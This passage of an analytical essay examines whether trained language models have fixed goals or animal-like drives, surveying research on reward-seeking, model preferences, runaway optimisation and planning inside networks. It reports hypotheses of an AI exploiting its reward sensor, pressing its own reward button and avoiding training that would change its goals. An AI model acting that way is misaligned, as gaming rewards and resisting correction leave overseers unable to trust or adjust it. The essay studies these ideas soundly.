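| Everyone wants water | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.26 |
| Travellers go where their need takes them | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.22 |

The network that predicts everyone will want water has the highest loss, even though it predicts the first traveller correctly. Lowering this one loss therefore favours a network that infers from the text what each character wants. These goals vary between characters and may conflict, as they do in an account of a negotiation.

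A network can represent a goal without having it, just as a detective can work out that a suspect wanted the inheritance without wanting it herself. The network also has no opportunity to bring anything about during next-token training. If a traveller in a story goes to a well, the author has already written "well", so the network's prediction cannot change where she goes. Training can lower the loss only by making the network's predictions more accurate.

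### Whether a predictor has goals of its own

For this reason, some people regard a language model as a predictor with no goal of its own. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, describe one version, which they trace to Shanahan and colleagues. On this view the model has no stable identity and is more like a very large number of possible characters at once, which the prompt narrows down. The same weights will produce text about finding water if the prompt asks for the diary of a thirsty traveller, and about finding bread if the traveller is hungry. Premise 4 would then be false because the network has no goal. Accurate prediction would not count as one either, since the network does nothing to make the world easier to predict.

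The view is harder to maintain once the network is in use. Each token it produces becomes part of the text it continues, so its output affects what it predicts next. If a developer connects it to a program that carries out commands, and the text is about an assistant trying to repair a website, the predicted commands will change the website. Together, the network, the prompt and the program represent an outcome and select actions to bring it about. Someone could still insist that the goal belongs to the character and not to the network, but the effect on the website would be the same.

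The characters may also be less changeable than the predictor view implies. Ajayi and colleagues cite experiments that link a model's persona to stable representations inside the network, which affect many aspects of its behaviour. If developers train the network until nearly every prompt brings out the same assistant, the assistant's goals are a lasting feature of the weights. The predictor view is therefore more convincing for a network that has had only next-token training than for the chatbots most people use.

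In both cases, the loss affects the network during training, much as fitness has had its effect on an animal by the time it is born. Hunger, by contrast, influences a person who is deciding whether to go into a bakery, and it fades after they eat. When a language model answers a question, its weights are normally fixed and nobody computes a loss, because there is no existing text to compare the answer with. The network does not become satisfied after a good prediction or more eager to predict well after a bad one.

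The text can change from moment to moment. A prompt might include a reading that puts a robot's battery at 10 per cent, and the network might then direct the robot to its charger. Such a message could serve part of the function of hunger, but only if the network has learned in training to respond that way.

### What reward changes

After next-token training, developers usually train the network on reward. The network produces an answer, some procedure gives the answer a score, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. In the simplest method the adjustment is

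change in weights = step size × reward × (gradient of log p(answer | prompt))

Next-token training adjusts a network's weights to make a human author's next token more probable. Later training on reward takes the gradient for the network's own answer, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that answer's probability fastest, and multiplies it by the reward. A positive reward makes the answer more probable, a negative reward makes it less probable, and a reward of zero leaves the weights unchanged. The network need not receive the reward as an input.

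In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) uses this fact to argue that trained systems will not mainly pursue reward. He counts a system as pursuing reward if it would reliably choose getting a reward without completing its task over completing the task without a reward. He imagines a person who presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. At that moment the network is processing the trash and the can, so the update strengthens whatever led it to pick up trash. The AI may later realise that it could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses, so it has no reason to want one. Likewise, if the walls were blue every time the AI earned a reward, we would not expect it to want blue walls. Turner later specified that the essay is about policy-gradient methods, which include the rule above.

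Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that aim for reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce animals that aim for fitness. He adds that selection for reward is equally strong selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If an AI earns reward exactly when the trash is in the can, a network whose goal is tidy rooms will score as well as one whose goal is reward.

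The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment under the essay that reward and task do not match so closely. If a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to select for that behavior. Lukas Finnveden also commented that even small differences between reward and task would matter, because an AI that learns from human feedback can almost always do slightly better by considering what will please the person giving the score.

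To illustrate the disagreement, the mechanical animal's engineer now gives it a reward of 1 whenever a sensor at the trough registers a visit, but the sensor misses one visit in twenty unless the animal leans on it. If the animal just goes to the water, it averages 0.95 per visit. If it does whatever sets off the sensor, it averages 1, and training will tend to favour that. With a perfect sensor, both behaviours would average 1, so the reward could not distinguish them.

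The advantage matters only if the network discovers it, because an animal that never leans on the sensor never earns anything extra for doing so. Steven Byrnes makes this point in the same discussion. He adds that a system that already wants to complete its task and understands its situation might deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it wants. He would weaken Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily".

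That weaker claim seems right, and it is enough to show that premise 4 is not true by definition. Turner's stronger prediction is less secure for language models. His trash-collecting AI starts out with no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, but a language model has already learned from text what rewards, tests and graders are. Turner acknowledges that he had not tried to analyse networks with such earlier training. He also suspects that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, so not all the human evidence supports his prediction. Christiano doubts that evidence from humans should count for much, because human brains do a great deal besides searching for behaviour that earns reward.

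*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from the safety organisation Redwood Research, treats both positions as hypotheses with the same kind of support, because each proposed motivation would lead to behaviour that scores well in training. It defines a motivation as a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. The result can be as small as closing an open bracket, so a network can have many motivations without any long-term goal. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the case for reward-seeking is that it is a simple goal and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. A network might instead acquire a separate tendency for each kind of task. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that motivations that produce nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results later.

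A network whose only final goal was reward would come close to premise 4, because that goal would never change. Its immediate goals would still vary, from a passing test in one conversation to a polite letter in the next, just as an animal with one formula for reward wants food in the morning and water at noon. A network with a mixture of task-specific tendencies would not fit the premise at all. Training on a single number does not determine which kind of network a developer will get.

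### Several scores and no hunger

The reward often has several sources. Developers may collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and use them to train a *preference model*, a second network that predicts such judgements and can score new answers. They may also have a model judge answers against written principles, or against a rubric that lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain. For some tasks a program can check the result, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a maths answer with the correct one. All these methods were in use by 2026.

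If someone asks for a program that makes bus timetables, tests can check whether it runs, and a rubric can give points for handling public holidays. A preference model can score the explanation, and a written principle might forbid revealing passengers' addresses. The training rule above needs one number for the whole answer, so developers must combine the scores.

A simple way to combine scores is to give each one a weight and add them up. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) says that Bai and colleagues combined helpfulness and harmlessness this way in one 2022 paper, but in another that year did not explain how they combined their scores. Pihlakas and Kuriakose would prefer a formula with diminishing returns, such as the sum of logarithms that Byrnes proposed for drives. An answer that scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness beats one that scores 5 for both if the scores are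 added, but loses if their logarithms are added.

These scores somewhat resemble a set of drives. They can conflict, and the network can give only one answer, just as an animal can take only one path. Their importance also varies with the situation, since privacy matters in a question about passengers but not in one about prime numbers. But the scores seldom depend on an internal state that the network's own actions change. In the maze, food was worth less to the animal once it had eaten. The reward for a harmless answer does not normally fall after ten harmless answers, and ten unhelpful answers do not increase the network's need to be helpful.

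Developers could build something closer to a drive by training an agent to keep a battery between two limits, showing it the charge at every step and rewarding recharging only when the charge is low. Nothing about neural networks rules this out, but the usual practice of scoring answers doesn't work this way.

### How consistent the choices are

If training has given a language model goals, they should show in what it chooses. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented two at a time, in both orders, and asked which the model would prefer. They then looked for a set of *utilities*, numbers that represent how much the model prefers each outcome, that would reproduce the choices. In their formula, the probability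 of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is how much that utility varies from one question to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. With average utilities of 2 and 1, and variances of 0.5 each, the model would choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The larger the model, the better a single set of utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, preferences formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, less than 1 per cent of the time. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all groups of three. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some rankings were probably not what any developer intended. For example, GPT-4o's choices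 implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Even if they are right, this does not support premise 4. A consistent ranking of 500 outcomes is no more a single goal than the maze animal's consistent trade-offs between food and water are. The ranking also does not resemble the training loss, since it concerns lives, policies and possessions, not the accuracy of predictions. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' rankings grow more alike with size because the models learn from much the same text. If so, the rankings would be a product of what people wrote, as we would expect on the predictor view.

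Ajayi and colleagues doubt that the choices are as orderly as they look, because it is often easy to fit utilities to a fixed list of choices. They took statements from the earlier study and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, forming seven-step ladders. A ladder about freedom of movement, for example, might run from a country that lets hardly anyone leave to one where everyone comes and goes freely. They compared every step of 100 ladders with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers a statement to some alternative, improving the statement should not make the model less likely to choose it.

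Across 16 model versions, only 59.5 per cent of the sequences never went down, although the models picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 97.3 per cent of the time. Larger models did not reliably score higher. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 per cent and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by between 17 and 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7. The models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, on which people disagree, and most consistent about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing contradictions in their training text.

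However, a model that rejected every version of a statement would get a perfect score on this test, because its sequence would stay at zero and never go down. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score (80.1 per cent) but the smallest share of sequences with a statistically reliable upward trend (58 per cent), so some of its apparent consistency may be indifference to how good the statement was.

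The same problem affects the comparison that matters most for premise 4. A version of GLM-4.5 that had only next-token training scored 10.1 per cent, against 79.5 per cent for the finished model without reasoning. Later training may have added much less consistency than these scores suggest, because Ajayi and colleagues scored the unfinished model from its probabilities. A finished model that nearly always gives the same answer to a question produces long flat stretches, which pass the test. Probabilities are likely to shift a little at every step, and one tiny dip is enough to fail. Apart from such dips, the unfinished model's choices did follow the ladders closely.

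### From choosing to doing

A model's ranking of outcomes matters more if it guides what the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether it does. They first measured how seven models ranked outcomes, and these rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, having been told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Sometimes the model had ranked that outcome high and sometimes low. Other models judged the work without knowing how its writer had ranked the outcome.

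Work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models could do better, since their work won 76.8 per cent of the time when Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal to make an effort. The outcomes also had some effect, as work for a clearly harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work for no stated cause. So the rankings predicted what the models would choose when asked but not how hard they would work. A person might also translate a letter equally well for either of two charities, and a model might not believe the sponsor is real. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that one overriding goal governs everything a model does.

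Other research also finds that models' answers about their preferences don't reliably predict their behaviour. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work in which a model's apparent consistency depended strongly on how researchers questioned it, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) reviews evidence that models' stated preferences often differ from what they do. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from models' choices between actions with uncertain results described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

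In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, then carry out the one they chose. The models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed a larger difference. Their preferences were also less often cyclic, which agrees with Mazeika and colleagues and contrasts with the ladder test, although the two measures of consistency differ.

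Wang and colleagues also let the models choose which questions to answer. For one type, called "leisure" questions, they had invited the models to write whatever they liked and then devised questions that such writing would answer well. Nearly every model preferred these to every other type, often by a wide margin. Questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome were unpopular with all 20 models.

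Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent because training objectives do not easily explain them. For example, developers often reward models for doing tedious work, yet the models are averse to it. The models may favor leisure questions simply because these call for text they already tend to produce, which would not require wanting anything. The aversion to tedium looks more like a drive, but the experiment does not show that it grows as dull work piles up or fades after a change of activity. If it does neither, it is a stable taste rather than a drive like hunger.

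### Keeping two quantities in balance

Pihlakas and Kuriakose came closest to testing whether a language model can behave as if it had drives. They gave two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, a simulated body whose state appeared as text. In the simplest task, one level drifted at random and the model chose how much to consume at each step. The model earned one point per unit consumed. When the level was more than ten units from its target, the model lost ten points for each unit of the difference. Both models mostly kept the level close to the target for 100 steps.

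With two such levels, both models had serious failures, even though the levels did not affect each other. In one run, GPT-4o mini began sensibly and then consumed more and more of the second resource. By step 99, the level was 10,984 units above its target of 100. The model consumed another 325 units at that step, which earned 325 points and incurred a penalty of over 100,000.

In another task, the models divided ten units at each step between two totals, with diminishing returns for each. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units between the totals at first, gave all ten to the first total from the eleventh step on, and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Its last ten units earned about 0.9 points in the first total and would have earned about 6.3 in the second. A hint about the need for balance improved performance but did not prevent all the failures.

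Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to that of a runaway optimiser, a system that pushes one quantity up at the expense of everything else. They consider whether training on a plain sum of scores teaches models to concentrate on one objective. That explanation fits the penalties badly, because even someone who just added up all the points in the two-level task would have stopped consuming long before the level reached 10,984.

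Another of their suggestions, that the models were imitating their own earlier answers, fits this run better. Over five consecutive steps, GPT-4o mini consumed 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 units of the second resource, and near the end it consumed 310, 315, 320 and 325. A next-token predictor given a series rising by fives tends to continue it, whatever is happening to the simulated body. Repeating the task without the history could test this. The current levels are enough to act on, so a model that had only been continuing a pattern should then do much better.

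Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest, citing work by Shen and colleagues, that long repetition may change a model's internal activity in a way that resembles boredom or fatigue. If so, the model would have a state that varies while it acts, contrary to premise 4. Pihlakas and Kuriakose did not measure such a state in these tasks.

The study's runs were selected to illustrate each kind of failure, it gives no overall failure rate, and much stronger models have appeared since. Its results still bear on premise 4, because they suggest that these two models had nothing as dependable as an animal's drives for keeping several levels in range, even when the prompt described the targets and the penalties. But the quantity that grew out of control varied. It was the second resource for GPT-4o mini and the first total for Claude 3.5 Haiku, often after a period in which the model had managed both. If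 training had built a fixed goal into the weights, its effect should have been visible from the first step.

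## Whether only competing drives can produce a goal-neutral planner

Language models do not seem to have anything as dependable as an animal's drives. If premise 5 is right that only competing drives can produce a goal-neutral planner, language models should not have one. But fixed habits may stop being enough for reasons that have little to do with drives.

### Tables and maps

Suppose the maze has 100 places and the animal can make four moves from each. To get to the water from anywhere, it could store the best move at each place, which takes 100 entries. It would need another 100 for food and 100 more for each further destination. Alternatively, it could store a map of where each move leads, which takes 400 entries and is the same for every destination.

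| Number of destinations | Entries in the tables | Entries in the map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 |
| 5 | 500 | 400 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 400 |

An animal with two drives, whose food and water never move, needs less storage if it uses tables. The map takes less storage with more than four destinations if we count entries, or more than 14 if we count bits. A map entry names one of 100 places, which takes seven bits, while a table entry names one of four moves, which takes two. The whole map takes 2,800 bits, and each table takes 200.

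This is only an illustration, and it ignores the effort of searching. An animal with a table looks up one entry and moves, whereas an animal with a map may have to consider hundreds of moves before it takes a step. Still, the example suggests that the number of destinations matters more than the number of drives. Dulberg and colleagues built four-drive agents with no built-in planner, and placed them in a world where each resource was most plentiful in one particular corner. By contrast, suppose an engineer builds a mechanical animal whose only task is to fill the trough. It first has to fetch a bucket, which people leave anywhere in the maze. This machine has one final goal and no drives, but it must be able to reach all 100 places, most of them as subgoals.

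Competing drives are therefore one way for a system to acquire many destinations. For premise 5 to be true, they would have to be the only way that leads to a planner.

### One final goal and many subgoals

johnswentworth gives a reason why one final goal could be enough. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program looks for routes from Los Angeles to places in between, such as Sacramento or San Francisco. Each of these is a route-finding problem too, so the program can run the same procedure again with a different end point. A planner that works this way has to accept many goals, even if its user never wants to go anywhere but Seattle.

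A single goal might also produce heuristics that serve many other goals, because problems in the same environment share constraints, as johnswentworth argues. Physics, the law, and shortages of time and money limit almost everything a person tries to do, and the same few shortages tend to cause most of the difficulty.

In an exchange with johnswentworth, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised two objections. First, if a system only ever pursues one final goal, training could give it heuristics that work only for that goal, since these would make it more efficient. Second, if part of the system selects the planner's goal, training could replace that part with a single built-in goal, such as getting reward.

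Premise 5 fails despite the objection about a built-in goal. johnswentworth replied that only the outermost goal would need to be fixed, and the planner would still take different subgoals as it worked. The engineer's machine could have "fill the trough" built in and still need a planner that accepts "reach the bucket" one day and "open the north gate" the next. Its one unchanging final goal would be consistent with premise 4, but its planner would contradict premise 5. Shah accepted that a trained system could have this structure and said he had not been thinking about reusing search for subgoals. He still expected trained systems to be closely adapted to their tasks, with search playing a minor part.

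His point about heuristics is harder to answer. Another participant in the debate cited Stockfish, a leading chess program. Its search could look for almost any result on the board, but its method of judging positions is specialised for winning. Someone who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible would have to develop a new way to judge positions, and its stored endgame results would be no help. A system trained for one goal can benefit from heuristics that suit its environment as well as heuristics that suit only that goal, so it would probably end up with some of each.

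The planner should then be more neutral when its subgoals are more varied. A chess program's subgoals are all arrangements of pieces. A program that repairs websites may have to find a file, understand an error message and persuade someone to grant it access, so heuristics that work across different kinds of problem would be more useful to it during training.

Subgoals that recur in exactly the same form give a system less reason to have a planner, because it can store their solutions. johnswentworth mentions storing solutions as a way to speed up search, but it can also replace search. If people only ever left the bucket in three places, tables for those places and the trough would have 400 entries, as many as the map. The case for a planner is therefore stronger when subgoals are similar in kind but differ in detail.

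### Whether training favours compact solutions

Even if a planner would be useful, training has to find it. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which johnswentworth quotes, gives an argument that it will. Some tasks require very complex behaviour. A network could store all the details of that behaviour, but storing a procedure that works them out may take much less space. Such a procedure can also identify the important features of a situation when the network encounters it, so the network needs to store less information about them in advance.

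johnswentworth argues that training favours the smaller solution because a solution that depends on fewer weights leaves the others free to vary. More settings of the weights then produce it. Take a toy network with ten weights, each of which can have ten values. A solution that fixes seven of them leaves 1,000 possible settings, and a solution that fixes four leaves 1,000,000. If training picked at random among the settings that worked, it would find the smaller solution a thousand times as often. johnswentworth expects this to lead to general-purpose search only if the training problems are varied enough and the network is capable of expressing such a procedure.

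Ivan Vendrov, in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects that search uses computation and memory inefficiently. He says the argument from compactness is much weaker when every candidate program has the same fixed amount of computation and training does not strongly favour short programs. In the maze with 100 destinations, the map saves 9,600 entries. But developers choose a network's size before training it, so a network with room for all 10,000 entries may gain little by leaving most of that room unused. Searching also uses part of the network's limited computation every time it acts. Vendrov adds that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent favours in realistic settings.

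In a comment under johnswentworth's post, Vendrov also questions whether training favours compact solutions. He believes that networks usually generalise well because of weight decay, a common penalty that keeps the sum of the squared weights small. This doesn't necessarily reduce the number of weights in use. For example, the penalty is lower for two weights of 2, whose squares add up to 8, than for weights of 3 and 0, whose squares add up to 9. Vendrov adds that if most of a network's weights were free to vary, developers should be able to make a copy of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, with a tenth or a hundredth as many weights. In practice, he wrote in 2022, they could only roughly halve the number before performance fell dramatically.

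Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that half the weights would still be a lot of freedom. He also doubted that each degree of freedom in a network corresponds to a single removable weight. He described unfinished mathematical work suggesting that networks with fewer independent features have more room for their weights to vary without raising the loss. If so, keeping weights small and keeping solutions simple might be nearly the same. Vendrov said a proof of this could change his mind.

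Vendrov thinks the argument from subgoals applies only to *recurrent* networks, which can save space by running the same planner weights repeatedly on many subgoals. Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed series of layers, and each layer usually has its own weights. If the tenth layer contained a planner and the twentieth had to plan for a subgoal, the twentieth would need its own copy. Five levels of subgoals could require five copies, which would remove most of the saving.

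This objection is weaker for a model that writes out its reasoning. It reruns all its layers for every token and can read what it has already written, so it could use the same weights to work on different subgoals in different paragraphs. Since 2022, developers have increasingly trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models have the kind of loop Vendrov thought was missing, although it runs through the text rather than inside a single pass through the network.

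Vendrov moved somewhat towards johnswentworth's position. He was impressed that ignoring constraints is a general way to produce heuristics, and became substantially more inclined to expect something like A-star search inside trained networks, despite the computation it requires.

*Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, part of the discussion of Vendrov's essay, treats search as a matter of degree. A program is more search-like if it lists possible actions and evaluates their consequences, and less so if it goes directly from input to action, as a thermostat does. It also claims that gradient descent does not select much for search-like programs, but that evolution does. If so, this is a better objection to the human comparison than premise 5. People might have a planner and networks lack one because evolution and gradient descent favour different kinds of program, not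 because of the number of drives.

### Unfamiliar problems

A preference for compact solutions is at most a bias towards planning. Thane Ruthenis, who also commented on johnswentworth's post, argues that the world puts direct pressure on agents to become general problem-solvers. Agents often face situations unlike any they have met before, so they can't have memorised the right response or even one close to it. If failure is fatal, only agents that can work out a response will survive. The pressure is greater when the whole environment is new, and Ruthenis suspects this is how human intelligence arose. johnswentworth agreed that the post had left out an important point.

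An animal can face new problems even without competing drives. If it wanted only water but had to find its way around a new maze every day, it would still meet unfamiliar obstacles. To get past them, it would need to pursue subgoals it had never had before, such as moving a fallen branch or crossing a ditch.

But an unfamiliar problem does not always require a planner. Someone who has never seen a particular kind of door handle can usually open the door, because the handle resembles others. Ruthenis says that machine learning creates a similar pressure, since developers do not usually repeat training examples. But a page of text that is new to a network can still closely resemble thousands it has seen. A mistake on that page is also not fatal, since it only changes the weights slightly and training continues. The pressure is therefore probably weaker in training than in evolution, except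 where the training problems differ so much that resemblance is little help.

### What an agent with many goals must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves one part of the argument without reference to drives. It shows that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

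The setting is an environment with a finite number of states, such as the places in a maze. In each state s, the agent chooses an action a, which leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can see which state it is in, always has at least two actions to choose from, and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model is a set of estimates of P for every combination of state, action and next state.

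The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence, so a repair with 12 steps has a depth of 12.

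The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that can also take account of the history so far. Its *failure rate* δ measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

Pr(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × Pr(best possible agent achieves it)

If the best agent would succeed with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed with a probability of at least 0.72.

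Theorem 1 states that for any n above 1, someone who could observe which action the agent chooses for each goal could calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 at a depth (n) of 101 and about 0.024 at a depth of 1,001. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the bound at the greater depth is only 0.071. An agent that achieves long sequences of subgoals must therefore contain accurate information about its world, even if it does much worse than the best agent. Rare events are an exception, because for a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.0047. That is nearly five times the probability, so the agent might contain almost no information about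 how rare the event is.

The proof offers the agent choices that reveal the odds. Suppose a gate in the maze opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The agent's goal is either to turn left and then have the gate open at most k times in ten pushes, or to turn right and then have it open more than k times. When k is 6, the gate has a 0.65 probability of opening more than six times, so the best agent turns right. When k is 7, the gate has a 0.62 probability of opening at most seven times, so the best agent turns left. Someone who saw only these first turns could infer that the gate opens about seven times in ten. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, and more pushes give a more precise estimate, so the error shrinks as the depth increases. An agent with a higher failure rate may switch at the wrong value of k, which makes the estimate less reliable.

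According to Theorem 2, even the best agent that seeks only immediate outcomes need not contain a world model. It needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Suppose the animal wants to be somewhere warm after one move, and every turn is equally likely to take it there. Turning left is then a best choice whether the chance of warmth is 10 per cent or 90 per cent, so we cannot infer that chance from the animal's choice.

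Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. All of them failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. At a depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was still just 0.034 for the agents with the most experience, compared with 0.157 for those with the least. These agents had an explicit world model and planned with it, although the recovery method used only their choices. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method can recover a model from behaviour under weaker conditions than the theorem's. It is not evidence that agents without a built-in model will develop one.

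Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could make some evolutionary explanations unnecessary. Other researchers have proposed that uncertain resources or a complicated social life led to abilities that depend on world models, such as imagining what might have happened. According to the theorem, even simple navigation tasks would require a world model if an animal had to succeed at the first attempt, perhaps because failure would kill it. This resembles Ruthenis's argument about unfamiliar problems. The need to succeed at the first attempt is a possible cause of these abilities, but the theorem is not evidence that our ancestors faced such tasks. The same need could also affect an animal with one drive as well as one with ten.

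### A world model is not a planner

Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their theorem applies to any policy that performs well enough, including an enormous list of the right action for every goal and history. Someone could extract the probabilities from such a list, even though the agent would only be looking up answers.

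A realistic agent could not store such a long list. Cifuentes (2026) notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. This makes planning more plausible in an agent that can achieve all of them, but it is again an argument from compactness and not part of the proof. Richens and colleagues' proof uses only a small family of these goals, and an agent could conceivably memorize the answers for that family.

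Cifuentes shows that an even simpler family of goals is enough, in which each goal offers just two sequences of subgoals. For the gate that opens on 70 per cent of pushes, a goal could offer a choice between a run of openings and a run of failures. The probability of three openings in a row is 0.343, of one failure 0.3, and of four openings in a row 0.240. The best agent therefore prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings. From these two choices, one can infer that the gate opens between 68 and 72 per cent of the time.

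Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half. The limit is one half because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would achieve at least half the best possible probability of success, yet nothing could be learned from its choices. The guarantee is looser for random agents. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the bound rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

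The theorem also extends to environments that the agent can observe only in part. It holds even if the maze is completely dark and the agent never knows where it is. This is because the goals refer to the agent's true location, whether or not the agent can detect it, and there is no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will reach the gate often enough to eventually make all its pushes. It needs intelligence only at the first turn, where it has to choose the alternative that is more likely to come true.

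Cifuentes acknowledges that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. It does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, because in a maze where every place looks the same, the best agent doesn't need to know anything about the layout. The dark maze also shows how little planning an agent with a model may do. An agent can satisfy the theorem on the goals used in the proof by calculating some odds, making one choice and then moving at random. It would contain accurate information about the gate without ever having worked out a route.

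The theorem by Richens and colleagues also depends on how many goals the agent can accept, not how many drives it has. An animal with two drives, each satisfied at one fixed place, has only two destinations, while a delivery robot with no drives may receive a different address from every customer. A single final goal with a hundred subgoals would not be enough for the proof, because the proof compares the agent's choices across different goals. The theorem therefore only indirectly supports johnswentworth's argument that one final goal can lead to a planner. It would apply to the part of the system that pursues subgoals if that part could pursue a wide enough range of them.

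An older result shows how much less a single goal requires. The good regulator theorem, published by Conant and Ashby in 1970, supposedly shows that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues, citing a 2021 discussion by Wentworth (johnswentworth), argue that it proves only that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. The theorem counts these responses as the model, even if they are the same in every state. If turning left at every junction always led the mechanical animal to the water, the rule "turn left" would count as a model of the maze. The rule would fail once the animal also had to fetch food, find the nest and collect the bucket in any order its owner chose.

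## Planning found in networks trained on one objective

Premise 5 would fail if even one network that never had competing drives contained a goal-neutral planner. Since 2023, researchers have looked for planning inside networks that find cheese in mazes, play chess, push boxes and write verse. A network counts against the premise only if it represents a plan, the plan guides what the network does, and the machinery behind the plan works for goals that training did not include.

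Researchers often begin with a *probe*, a small classifier used to predict something from a network's internal activity. If a probe could predict, while the mechanical animal was still at the entrance, that it would turn left at the third junction, the network would contain information about its future moves but might not be using that information. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, warns that a probe may also pick up the wrong thing, as when one that seems to detect how safe the king is in a chess program is responding to the number of pieces on the board. The usual remedy is to change the activity and see whether behaviour changes as expected from the supposed plan.

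### Pushing boxes

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies both methods to a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The network learned from reward over 250 million steps. Its designers gave it no explicit world model or search procedure, but its layers run three times before each move and keep some of their activity from one run to the next.

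The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes did far better with the network's activity as input than with only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

These routes changed as the network worked. It extended some forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets, and when a short route was blocked, it sometimes switched to a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate, as one would expect if the network used the extra time to improve its plan.

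To test whether the plans mattered, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Without intervention, the network takes the short path. They then added the activity that represents "the player will never step here" to squares on the short path, and the activity for the appropriate direction at the start of the long path. With these edits in the third layer, the network solved the level by the long path 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random edits of similar size. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the network push a box along a needlessly long route. Edits to the third layer succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time, but edits to the first layer succeeded only 56.2 per cent of the time.

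In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of how a similar Sokoban network plans. The network stores its planned moves in particular channels, which are grids of activity laid over the board. The weights connecting these channels encode how each action changes a position, so the network can extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can form. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these weights as part of a learned world model.

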